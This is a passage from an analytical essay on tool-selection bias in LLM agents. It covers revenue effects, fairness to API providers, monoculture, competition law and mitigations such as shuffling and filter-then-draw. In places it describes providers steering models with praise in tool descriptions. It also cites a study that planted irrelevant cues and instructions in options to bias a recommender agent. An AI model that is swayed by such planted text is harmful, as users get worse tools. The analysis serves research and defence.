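Tool marketplaces commonly charge per request, so Blankenstein and colleagues expect a tool that models pick ten times as often as its equivalent to earn ten times as much. This is right if both charge the same price. But some providers don't want more calls, such as the developer of a free weather tool who pays for the server and may get nothing back, so that each extra call is a cost. The argument therefore applies mainly to paid tools and to free ones that benefit their providers in some other way, such as by bringing in customers for a paid plan.

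To show how much money is involved, Blankenstein and colleagues report that RapidAPI handles over 9 billion requests a month and recommends a price of at least $0.00003 per call. Multiplying the two gives $270,000 a month, or $3.24 million a year, but this total is a poor measure of the effect of the bias.

The $270,000 covers all calls, most of which may come from ordinary software that doesn't use a language model. Blankenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the share from agents is unclear. The figure also includes revenue that providers would have earned without the bias. If agents made a tenth of the calls, always chose among equivalent tools, and would have to move 33 per cent of their calls to reach equal shares, the misdirected revenue would be about $8,900 a month across the platform. At the minimum price, a million calls bring in only $30.

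That price is a recommended minimum, though, and the average could be far higher. At a hundred times the price, the misdirected revenue would be about $890,000 a month. Blankenstein and colleagues also cite an estimate of $18 billion for the worldwide API marketplace in 2024, which is more than 5,000 times their yearly figure for RapidAPI. Nobody can tell from these numbers whether the bias costs providers a little or a lot.

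The bias mostly moves money from one provider to another. Whether that is unfair depends on what the providers are owed, so a better estimate wouldn't settle the question either.

### Who could owe a provider anything

The philosopher John Broome (1991), in *Fairness*, distinguishes claims from other reasons for giving someone a good. A claim is a duty owed to that particular person. It can come from sources such as a need, a right or a debt of gratitude, but wanting or even needing something isn't enough by itself. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, gives the example of someone who needs an onion to cook dinner. A neighbour they have helped before might owe them one, but hardly anyone else does.

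Wanting more calls doesn't seem to give a provider a claim to them. Providers compete, like bakers, and a baker has no claim to business from people who walk past the shop. If a user could pick service A every day for no reason without wronging the provider of service D, it is hard to see how the user could wrong that provider by letting an assistant choose.

Other parties have closer ties to providers than the user does:

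| Party | Tie to the providers | Does it owe them an equal chance? |
|---|---|---|
| User | Usually none | No |
| Developer of the application | Decides which tools to connect | Not unless it has promised to be neutral |
| Marketplace or directory | Invites providers to list their tools and sets the rules | Plausibly, within those rules |
| Maker of the model | Shapes the model's tendencies and may run a directory | Plausibly, if it runs one |

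The bias is most plausibly unfair in a marketplace, because providers spend time and money listing their tools there and expect to be considered. OpenAI's "fair play" rule, for example, forbids providers from steering the model away from rivals' tools or interfering with "fair discovery". The rule restricts what providers may do to one another and doesn't promise anyone a share of calls, but a provider who follows it could reasonably object if the platform let list order decide who gets the business.

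An agent's duty to its user leaves no room for an obligation to treat providers equally when one tool serves the user better. If the tools are equivalent, the user's interests don't favour either, so the platform can give providers an equal chance with little or no harm to the user. Whether it owes them that chance needs a separate argument, and the platform's own rules and promises are a firmer basis for one than any general right to customers.

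Piller points out that Broome's theory also doesn't specify what a claim is a claim to. A provider might have a claim to an equal number of calls, to equal revenue or only to consideration on the merits. Equal revenue would have odd results, because a service that charged twice as much would be due half as many calls. Consideration on the merits is the most plausible of the three and the most modest. It rules out choosing by list order, but not preferring a tool whose description gives better evidence of quality.

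Any claim to fair treatment belongs to the provider, not the listing. If A's provider listed the same service under five names and four rivals had one listing each, equal chances for every listing would give A five ninths of the calls. The provider would not have earned that share by adding four listings.

### Equal claims and lotteries

If the providers have equal claims, Broome's theory explains why they should get equal chances. Its central principle is to treat equal claims equally. Fairness in this sense is purely comparative, so giving every claimant nothing is perfectly fair. An application could be fair to the five weather services by calling none of them, but then the user would get no forecast. Broome accepts that other considerations can outweigh fairness, and the benefit to the user surely does here.

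When only one service can get the call, Broome regards a lottery as the second-best option. A lottery gives the services equal chances but not equal outcomes, since only one gets the call. It is still fairer than simply giving the call to A.

Piller contrasts this with the view, defended by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, that a lottery divides a good that can't be physically divided. If there are G units of the good and P people entitled to it, each person gets a chance of G/P. With one call and five services, each service gets a one-in-five chance, which is the equal-shares standard. Piller objects that this doesn't really divide the good, since one claimant still gets all of it.

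The disagreement matters most for goods that someone can give out only once, such as a single dose of medicine. Weather requests keep coming, so an application with 500 of them can rotate through five services and send exactly 100 to each. On Broome's account this should be fairer than a lottery, because the services get the same number of calls as well as the same chance. The equal-claims argument therefore supports random selection mainly for applications that handle few requests or can't keep track of earlier ones.

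Tool-selection bias could be seen as a natural lottery among providers, because nobody planned for one weather service's wording to beat another's, and before the model was trained any of them could have become the favourite. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, argues that an artificial lottery can be preferable to a "natural" one when people suspect that the natural one is biased. This suspicion is well founded for tools, because providers can tune their descriptions and some companies appear in far more training text than others. The natural lottery also happens only once per model, and the winner keeps its advantage for as long as people use that model.

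When claims differ in strength, Broome thinks people should get satisfaction in proportion to their claims, so weaker claims deserve some chance of being met. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects with a case in which one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance for the second person seems wrong. Piller thinks a weighted lottery seems fair when two claims are almost equal, but that Broome's own theory favours satisfying the stronger claim outright when the difference is large.

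If a provider's claim to be called grows with the quality of its service, a provider whose tool often fails has little to complain about when agents never call it. Losing every call over a difference that no user would notice is much harder to justify. Broome makes the same point about food in *Selecting people randomly* (1984). He argues that if two equally needy people should each have a 50 per cent chance of getting it, it is implausible that one person's chance should fall to zero if they are very slightly less needy.

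### The precedent in search rankings

Singh and Joachims (2018) made a similar argument about search results in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*. They argue that a ranking system has responsibilities to the items it ranks as well as to its users, because an item's position can determine whether a job applicant gets an interview or an Airbnb host gets a guest.

In Singh and Joachims's main example, an employer sees a ranked list of three men and three women. The men's relevance scores are 0.03 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the men take the top three places. Attention falls quickly down the list. By their formula, the average woman gets about 45 per cent less exposure than the average man, although they put the figure at 30 per cent. Tool selection is more extreme, because providers whose tools aren't chosen get no exposure at all.

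Singh and Joachims then calculate the most useful ranking that gives both groups equal average exposure. In the example, this ranking lowers the standard measure of usefulness to employers by less than half a per cent, because the applicants' scores are nearly equal. If the women's scores were 0.03 or less, the same rule would put a poor match in roughly every second place.

They define three rules of this kind for groups, and allow a group to consist of a single item. Write *e* for an item's exposure and *u* for its relevance. If the chance of a click is exposure times relevance, the rules for single items are:

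| Rule | What must be equal for all items | Result for equally relevant items |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | *e* | Equal exposure |
| Disparate treatment | *e* / *u* | Equal exposure |
| Disparate impact | (*e* × *u*) / *u*, which is just *e* | Equal exposure |

All three rules require equal shares for equally relevant items, so anyone who accepts one of them for tools must accept equal shares for equivalent tools. When tools differ in quality, disparate treatment gives a better tool more calls, while the other two rules give every tool the same number, however bad it is. Singh and Joachims themselves doubt that the disparate impact rule makes sense for individual items.

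Equal exposure may also not be enough to make selection fair. *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) shows that a ranking can allocate exposure fairly even though one item would still benefit from swapping places with another. The items get the exposure they are due but benefit from it unequally. This gap between exposure and benefit is smaller for tools that charge per call, because each call earns money.

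This work shows how to put a fairness requirement into practice, but it doesn't establish that items have a claim to fair treatment. Singh and Joachims say that the answer depends on the application, and that people may not want to give strong rights to library books when a reader is looking for one. A weather service, like a book, has no interests of its own, so any claim belongs to the person or company behind it. A developer who lives on the income from one API is in much the same position as an Airbnb host, whereas the case for protecting a large company's share of weather requests is weaker.

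### Companies and protected groups

Much of the concern about biased algorithms is about discrimination by race, sex or other legally protected characteristics. Providers aren't a protected group, and Blankenstein and colleagues state that their study doesn't involve any sensitive attributes. It would be a mistake to treat a dispute between weather companies as morally equivalent to racial discrimination.

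However, fairness also applies beyond protected groups. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, separates group fairness from individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for individuals who are similar in task-relevant ways. According to the survey, rules about exposure can serve either aim. For two individual candidates, the unfairness is the difference in their exposure. Singh and Joachims use "protected group" in a broad sense, with products from different manufacturers as an example.

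The objection therefore shows only that the bias is a less serious wrong than discrimination against people. Tool choice could also involve group discrimination. If models picked tools less often when their descriptions were written by developers who speak English as a second language, the bias would systematically favour native speakers. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the BiasBusters experiments used only English requests.

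### Why not write a better description?

Even if the providers' claims are equal, a defender of the current situation could say that wording is a legitimate basis for the choice, because every provider is free to improve its own. Good packaging helps a product sell, and few people consider this unfair to its rivals.

The reply has some merit. Clear descriptions help models call tools correctly, and a provider who left an input unexplained can fix that quickly. But providers can't control several other things that make models more likely to choose a tool, such as its place in the list or how often the provider's name appeared in training text.

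Competition between providers is also fair only if they have some idea of what leads a model to choose a tool. Edits that make one model choose a tool more often may have little effect on another, and a model can change without notice. In early runs of the BiasBusters experiments, DeepSeek's choices within some groups of tools varied unusually widely. Blankenstein and colleagues traced this to an unannounced update of the model between runs. After such an update, a provider could suddenly lose calls even if its tool's text hadn't changed.

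Providers can't all gain from better wording, because praise helps a tool only if its rivals have less of it. Each provider has a reason to add praise whatever the others do, but if they all add it, they gain nothing as a group and their descriptions become less informative. A provider who refuses to exaggerate loses calls to one who exaggerates, and so has a stronger complaint than a provider who merely wrote a dull description.

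### Distorted competition without a wronged provider

A bias can damage a market even if no provider is entitled to anything. It distorts competition when it makes sales depend less on quality and price, which harms users in general as well as particular companies.

Suppose E's provider has $10,000 to spend. It could use the money to cut failed calls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, or to test descriptions until models pick E more often. Models choose tools without data on failure rates, so reducing failures may bring no new calls from agents that are choosing a tool for the first time, while changing the description could multiply them. A sensible provider would spend the money on the description. Users would then get a less reliable service than they could have had, even though nobody has treated E's rivals unfairly by ordinary business standards.

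The two complaints can require opposite remedies. If a marketplace split calls equally among all weather services, regardless of quality, it would treat every provider the same, but none would gain calls by improving. Equal shares avoid this problem only if they are limited to tools of similar quality, so that a provider can lose its share if its tool becomes worse than the others.

Blankenstein and colleagues also expect developers to lose trust in marketplaces if traffic depends on arbitrary features of metadata. Developers might then write particular APIs directly into their applications, which would weaken the marketplaces and send more of the traffic to a few tools. The prediction is plausible, but they offer no evidence that this has begun to happen.

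The argument that the bias distorts competition is stronger than the argument that it is unfair, because it can be sound even if no one owes providers an equal chance. But it depends on how tools differ in practice. If five services are identical and will stay that way, a preference for one of them takes revenue from the others without sending users to a worse service.

### When many models share a favourite

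A provider can make up for calls lost from one model only if other models have different biases. Suppose five models each handle a fifth of all weather requests. If one gives provider D only 5 per cent of its calls and the other four give it 23.75 per cent each, D still gets 20 per cent overall. If all five give D 5 per cent, it gets only 5 per cent overall.

Five of the seven models in the BiasBusters study tended to favour the same tools. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in web search. Of the twelve sites they examined most closely, only two were preferred by one model and avoided by another. They also warn that existing preferences could grow stronger if agents' selections feed back into training.

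Researchers call this kind of situation algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region where every farm grows the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied it in hiring. In their model, two firms each hire one applicant from the same pool, choosing in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. They proved that, under two fairly mild conditions, both firms can find it rational to use the algorithm even though they would hire better people on average if neither did.

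In a made-up example of how this can happen, one of three applicants is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. Each firm's own evaluator puts the outstanding applicant first half the time and otherwise ranks all three at random. The shared algorithm works the same way but is right 70 per cent of the time.

| Choice of ranking | Chance that one of the firms hires the outstanding applicant |
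|---|---|
| Both firms use their own evaluators | 91.7% |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 90.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other uses. If the other firm uses its own evaluator, switching to the algorithm raises a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant from 46 to 54 per cent. If the other uses the algorithm, switching raises the chance from 41 to 45 per cent. But when both use it, the second firm repeats the first one's mistake, whereas a separate evaluator might notice the applicant whom the first overlooked.

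This result doesn't carry over directly to tools. An applicant can take only one job, so the second firm has to choose from those who remain. A weather service can answer any number of requests, so one model's call to A doesn't stop another from calling A. Even in hiring, the loss may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a bound on it in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

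One concern that Kleinberg and Raghavan mention but don't model does carry over. If every employer uses the same algorithm, an applicant that it happens to rank low can be shut out of the whole market. The harm to that applicant is the same whether the average hire gets better or worse. A weather service that several leading models avoid is in a similar position, and its provider can't make up the loss by finding customers whose assistants use a different model.

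How serious this is depends on how much business comes through agents. Suppose D gets 20 per cent of the calls from ordinary software but only 5 per cent of those from agents. If agents make a tenth of all calls, D's total share is 18.5 per cent, which its provider might hardly notice. If agents make nine tenths of all calls, D's share is 6.5 per cent.

Scale also strengthens the case that somebody owes providers fair treatment. One shopper's whim doesn't decide what other shoppers buy, but a preference built into a model that millions of people use works more like a rule of the market. Those who set such rules usually have to be able to justify them to the people they affect. The model's maker would therefore have a reason to check whether its model avoids D, and to correct the preference if it has no good basis, though this wouldn't entitle D to a fifth of all calls.

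### Competition law and AI agents

The special duties that competition law sometimes imposes on powerful companies mostly concern how they treat their own services. Article 6(5) of the European Union's Digital Markets Act bars the large platforms that the EU has designated as "gatekeepers" from ranking their own products and services above similar ones from other companies. A model that favours its maker's cloud services, as Catal and colleagues found in some cases, raises a similar concern. This concern doesn't apply when a model favours an unrelated weather company because of the wording of its tool description, since the model's maker isn't promoting anything of its own.

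It is also uncertain how far the Act applies to agents. ICLE's white paper *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* points out that lawmakers designed it with large platforms that favour their own services in mind, not AI specifically. The law firm Hogan Lovells writes that AI agents have no clear category under the Act, although the European Commission already treats some AI-enabled services as relevant to existing obligations.

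The Commission published its first review of the Act in April 2026. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (2026), many of those consulted wanted the Act to cover AI and cloud computing, but the Commission will concentrate on enforcing the existing rules. MLex's *AI and cloud warrant further DMA scrutiny, EU's review report says* (2026) adds that scrutiny of both sectors will be a priority. No official decision seems to have applied Article 6(5) to an agent's choice of tools. Even if one did, a provider that loses calls to an unrelated rival would need another legal basis for a complaint.

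## Ways to even out the choice

Competition law currently offers little help to providers when models avoid their tools, so any correction has to come from the people who build agents, run registries and train models. The easiest thing to change is the order in which the model sees the tools.

### Shuffling the list

An application can put the tools in a random order before it passes them to the model. Whether this helps depends on what the model goes by. Suppose a model considers only places, and picks whatever is in place j with probability qⱼ. If every order is equally likely, service A has a 1/K chance of being in each of the K places, so its share of the calls is

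(1/K) × q₁ + (1/K) × q₂ + … + (1/K) × q_K = 1/K,

because the q's add up to 1. For a model that always takes the first place, q₁ is 1 and the rest are 0. Random order turns its choice into an equal lottery among the services, and does the same for a model that favours the last place or the middle.

Shuffling the list of tools does not remove a preference for a particular tool. If a model picks tool A with probability *a* in every order, A's average share over all orders is still *a*. Many models probably choose partly by position and partly by tool. If a model chooses by position in 60 per cent of trials and calls A in the rest, then with five tools in random order A gets 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 52 per cent of calls.

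Blankenstein and colleagues define API bias over all orders of the list, so the API score estimates the bias that would remain after shuffling. Even the lowest API score among the seven models was about 0.25. Shuffling wouldn't lower the position score, because the model would still choose whichever tool came first as often as before.

That is enough for the providers, but not for a user whose tools differ in quality. When Wang's tests added praise to a tool whose numerical limit was too low, GPT-5.4 nano's success depended mostly on which tool came first, so with a random order the user would get the right tool only about half the time.

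Shuffling is easy to program, but it can make requests slower and more expensive. AI companies store the work of processing the start of a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt starts the same way. Changing the order of the tools interferes with this reuse, so the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that servers return their tools in the same order each time. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had this problem because its tool order changed between turns of a session. OpenAI fixed it by sorting the tools by name, as described in *Fix cache hit rate by making MCP tools order deterministic*.

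Sorting by name gives every user with the same tools the same order, so any advantage of first place always goes to the same provider. A provider could gain calls by choosing a name early in the alphabet. A developer could avoid this and keep most of the savings by choosing a random order at the start of each conversation and keeping it until the end. If the developer used only the five rotations of a five-tool list, there would be only five versions to store. The rule for servers doesn't prevent this reordering, because the host can rearrange the tools after fetching them.

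### Filtering, then drawing at random

Evening out a preference for a particular tool means changing how the agent chooses. Blankenstein and colleagues start from the observation that models can often recognise which tools would do a job, even when they choose unevenly among them. Their method separates the two steps:

1. A small model, Qwen3-14B, receives the request and the list of candidate tools. It has instructions to return only the tools that can do the task, as a bare list.
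2. The software draws one tool from that list, giving each the same probability.
3. The drawn tool replaces the original list in the main model's prompt, and the main model calls it.

If the filter returns all K suitable tools, each has a 1/K chance of selection, whatever its wording or place in the list.

The researchers tested the filter on 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate tools, of which two to five could do the task. Its precision, the fraction of returned tools that were suitable, was 0.996. Its recall, the fraction of suitable tools that it returned, was 0.886, so it left out about one in nine suitable tools.

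With GPT-4.1 mini on the main benchmark, the whole method reduced API bias from 0.338 to 0.108 and position bias from 0.422 to 0.079, lowering the combined score from 0.380 to 0.094. A perfectly even chooser would still score about 0.036 by chance, so the method removed most of the measurable bias. Part of the remaining bias came from the weather tool that GPT-4.1 mini underused even on its own.

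This was an easy test for the filter because all five tools in each group could do the task, so there was nothing to remove. A random draw without a filter should have done at least as well. The result shows that when every candidate is suitable, the filter doesn't make the draw much less even. On a real shortlist, some tools are unsuitable and the filter has to remove them.

### Which tools the filter leaves out

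The separate test of the filter included such mixed lists. Its performance depended on how many of the eight candidates were suitable:

| Suitable tools | Requests | Recall | Returned exactly the suitable tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 77.2% | 54.3% |
| 3 | 200 | 88.5% | 73.5% |
| 4 | 300 | 96.3% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 200 | 86.1% | 53.5% |

When two tools were suitable, the filter often left only one, so there was no draw. The 300 requests had 600 suitable tools in total, and the filter returned 463 of them and no unsuitable ones. It returned both tools for 163 requests and missed at least one for each of the other 137. Since it missed 137 tools in all, it must have left exactly one tool for each of those requests, which were about 46 per cent of the total.

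How much this matters depends on which tool the filter drops. Suppose A and B were always the two suitable services, and the filter dropped one of them in 46 per cent of cases. If it dropped each equally often, both would still get half the calls. If it always dropped B, A would get all the calls in those cases and half in the rest, or 73 per cent overall. Recall would be 77 per cent either way.

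Blankenstein and colleagues infer from the overall recall of 0.886 that the filter is not itself biased on average. Average recall can't establish that, because it doesn't show whether the filter consistently leaves out the same tools. Showing that requires the recall for each tool. A developer who adopts the method without checking this may be replacing the main model's bias with the small model's.

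The filter also relies on text written by the providers, so a tool falsely described as covering Paris could pass it and be as likely to be chosen as tools that do cover it. The developer would also have to count several listings of one service as a single tool.

Developers can adopt the method without the cooperation of registries or model makers. It adds a model call before each tool choice, which the user has to wait for, but it shortens the main model's prompt. Shorter lists can also help a model choose correctly. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1 per cent of the time from lists whose length varied with the request, compared with 87.1 per cent when it always saw five tools. The gap was wider when the right tool was on the list but the search hadn't ranked it first (76.8 against 60.9 per cent). In *OSWorld-MCP*, accuracy on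 tasks where a tool helps fell from 24.9 to 18.0 per cent when the researchers removed the filter and gave the model all 158 tools.

A filter designed for accuracy isn't necessarily fair, though. Cutting the list as far as possible makes sense if only one tool is right, but if five are right, cutting it to two excludes three providers before any draw.

If the application replaces the whole list with one tool and that service is down, the main model has no alternative, so the application has to draw again. The filter also selects tools based only on the current request, so it can't account for a user having asked for service C by name earlier in the conversation. A developer would have to skip the draw in such cases.

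### Drawing only among tools that perform equally well

The filter checks only whether a tool can do the task, so the draw still faces the common objection that equal shares ignore differences in quality. A developer could mostly address this by measuring how well the suitable tools perform and drawing only among those that tie for best.

The host is well placed to collect the data because it sends each call and sees the result. Its records would show errors, delays and often the price, though not whether a forecast turned out to be right. But small differences between services take many calls to detect. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power), telling a success rate of 95 per cent from one of 90 per cent takes about 430 calls to each service. Telling 95 from 94 per cent takes about 8,100. A large platform could collect that many in a day,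 but a small developer might never do so and would have to rely on shared measurements, perhaps from a registry.

The developer also has to decide what counts as a tie. With a margin of two percentage points, for example, services that answer 95 and 94 per cent of calls would share the traffic equally, while one that answers 75 per cent would get no calls. The developer would then have no new evidence about that service. Sending it 2 per cent of the calls would show whether its provider had fixed the problem, and would lower the overall success rate by only about 0.4 percentage points.

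No study of tool selection seems to have tested such a scheme. It would give providers a reason to improve their services, but someone would have to choose the measure, and a platform that ranks services by speed will favour different companies from one that ranks them by price.

### Rewriting the listings

A registry can reduce the bias for every agent that uses it by changing what the listings contain. Wang tested this with pairs of tools. In each pair, one tool could do the task, and the other had a numerical limit too low for the task but was praised in its listing. Each pair appeared in three formats: ordinary prose, labelled fields including one for sales text, and the same fields without sales text. The table shows how often the models picked the capable tool.

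| Format | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with praise | 49% | 89% |
| Fields, with praise in a separate field | 75% | 87% |
| Fields without praise | 88% | 100% |

For nano, the fields alone added about 26 points and removing the praise added another 12 or 13. For mini, the fields made no clear difference and all of the gain came from removing the praise.

Nano did almost as well with prose that contained no praise, picking the capable tool in 84 per cent of trials. The fields therefore helped mainly by weakening the effect of praise, not by making the numbers easier to compare. A registry could get most of the benefit by deleting the praise, but someone would have to read each description and decide what counts as praise. Fixed fields for limits and functions avoid this step because they leave no place for praise.

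The fields raised nano's success from 43 to 100 per cent in the web search task, but only from 28 to 70 per cent in the file task, which mixed megabytes and gigabytes. Wang suggests stating limits in the units that requests use, which would take a registry little effort. Verifying the fields would take more work. A provider can enter a false limit as easily as write a false sentence, and Wang didn't test a registry that checks the fields.

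Standardised fields could also make list order matter more when tools are equally good, because they make listings look more alike, and models rely heavily on order when listings are identical. A registry that standardises its listings should therefore also shuffle them.

Registries could go further and standardise the inputs. Li and colleagues found larger effects from input names and structure than from any other part of the metadata, so an email registry that gave every tool the inputs "to", "subject" and "body" would remove much of the difference between them. Someone would have to translate between the standard inputs and each provider's own, and the choice of standard would need testing. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, gave eleven models up to 32 versions of the same tools, for example with one tool split into several. Success rates ranged from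 zero to 97 per cent depending only on the version. The experiment tested task completion rather than choice between providers, but a badly chosen standard could make every tool in a registry harder to use.

Some directories already restrict what providers may write. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* ban unverifiable claims and comparisons with other products in plugin descriptions, and they ban words such as "best" and "official" in tool names. They also require tool descriptions to mention relevant limitations. Anthropic rejects tool descriptions that promote products or interfere with calls to other tools. The description "A world-class weather forecast tool" seems to break both companies' rules. Enforcing the rules mostly takes reviewers' time, and the rules don't protect agents that find their tools outside these directories.

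It wouldn't work to ask providers to show restraint individually. Suppose two equal tools share the calls evenly, and praise multiplies a tool's odds of selection by κ. If one provider adds praise and the other doesn't, its share rises from 1/2 to κ/(κ + 1). If the other has already added praise, matching it raises the share from 1/(κ + 1) to 1/2. The gain is the same in both cases:

κ/(κ + 1) − 1/2.

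Wang estimates κ at about 23 for nano, so a provider that adds praise gains 0.46 of all calls, or 92 per cent of its equal share. For mini, where κ is about 10, the gain is 82 per cent of that share. Praise is therefore worth adding unless it costs nearly as much as the value of all the traffic the provider would otherwise get. If the registry hides praise from the model, κ is 1 and the gain is zero.

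### Labels and warnings

A less drastic option is to keep the sales text and tell the model about it. In exploratory tests on three kinds of consumer task, Wang tried a "Sponsored" label, a star rating and a system prompt warning that some tools were commercial partners. The table shows how many percentage points each raised or lowered the share of choices that went to the tool with the sales text.

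| Model | "Sponsored" label | Star rating | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3 | −13 | +1 |
| o4-mini | −34 | −42 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −26 | −32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −27 | −13 | +3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −29 | −15 | −12 |

The label had a large effect on every model except DeepSeek-V3, but most models still chose the promoted tool more often. The warning had a clear effect only on Claude.

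A label also requires someone to know which tools are sponsored. That is simple when a registry sells placement, but Anthropic calls its directory "a level playing field" and has no preferred connectors to label. Most of the bias doesn't come from sponsorship. A weather service that gets extra calls because its input is called "location" hasn't paid anyone, so labelling it as sponsored would be misleading.

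Warnings may work better when they tell the model what to do. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose among papers, products and job candidates, with one option slightly better than the rest. They then added something irrelevant to a weaker option, such as a famous affiliation, a claim of popularity or an instruction to pick it. They tested nine combinations with a system prompt that told GPT-4o to guard against biases and put quality first. In those combinations, the additions lowered accuracy by an average of 11.5 points without the warning and 3 points with it.

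The two warnings differed in wording, and Wang didn't test GPT-4o's response, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. The improvement Tang and colleagues found also depended on one option being better than the others. Telling a model to put quality first doesn't help it choose among five equally good weather services. Still, a warning adds only a few words to the prompt, so it is worth trying wherever tools differ in quality.

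### Changing the model

A model's maker, or anyone who runs an open-weight model, can try to remove the bias from the model itself. Developers who use a closed model over the internet can't, because they have no access to its internal workings.

*Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* uses TBFAIR to counter a model's tendency to keep reusing a tool in a conversation. TBFAIR identifies the neurons, or small calculating units, that contribute to this bias and alters their activity. The paper reports that changing only a small fraction of the neurons significantly reduced the bias, and the model could still call tools properly. The change has to be selective because it is often reasonable to reuse a tool that has just worked.

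Experiments on a related fault suggest that changing a model internally can work better than giving it instructions. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) studies models that call tools unsuited to the request. Rebalancing the model's attention, which determines how much each part of the prompt influences each step, cut such calls by an average of 45.55 per cent, compared with 11.19 per cent for instructions in the prompt. The adjustment also worked on tools that the researchers hadn't used to find it, and had almost no effect on general tool use. However, it was designed to correct plainly wrong calls, so it may not even out choices among tools that are all suitable.

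Another approach is to train the model to ignore order. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this for multiple-choice questions and for judging which of two answers is better. The model answers each question with the options in different orders, using two orders for a pair of options and five for a set of four. Each response earns one reward for being correct and another for agreeing with the responses given in other orders. Training strengthens responses whose reward is above the average across all orders, so an answer that is correct only in a favourable order gains less.

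On MT-Bench, a test of judging, training raised the share of pairs for which Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer in both orders from 25.2 to 88.0 per cent. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning in general, since the standard method, which treats each order as a separate question, reached 80.6 per cent. The training takes extra computation because the model has to answer every question in several orders. Using all 24 orders of four options, rather than five of them, would have taken nearly five times as much computation for a gain of two points on one measure in one test.

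For equivalent tools, the reward for consistency would encourage the wrong behaviour. The table shows the reward for three ways of choosing between two equal tools, A and B, when the model sees them in both orders.

| Rule | Average reward for consistency | Shares when the list order is random |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the first tool | −1 | 50% each |
| Draw at random | 0 | 50% each |
| Always pick A | +1 | A gets 100% |

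A model that always picks the first tool would get a higher reward by always picking the same tool, wherever it appears in the list. Training would then have replaced a bias that shuffling can fix with one that it can't. Zheng and colleagues designed the reward for questions with a right answer and never tested it on tools. It would suit the filtering step better than the final choice, because whether a service can report the weather in Paris has a right answer that shouldn't depend on the order of the list.
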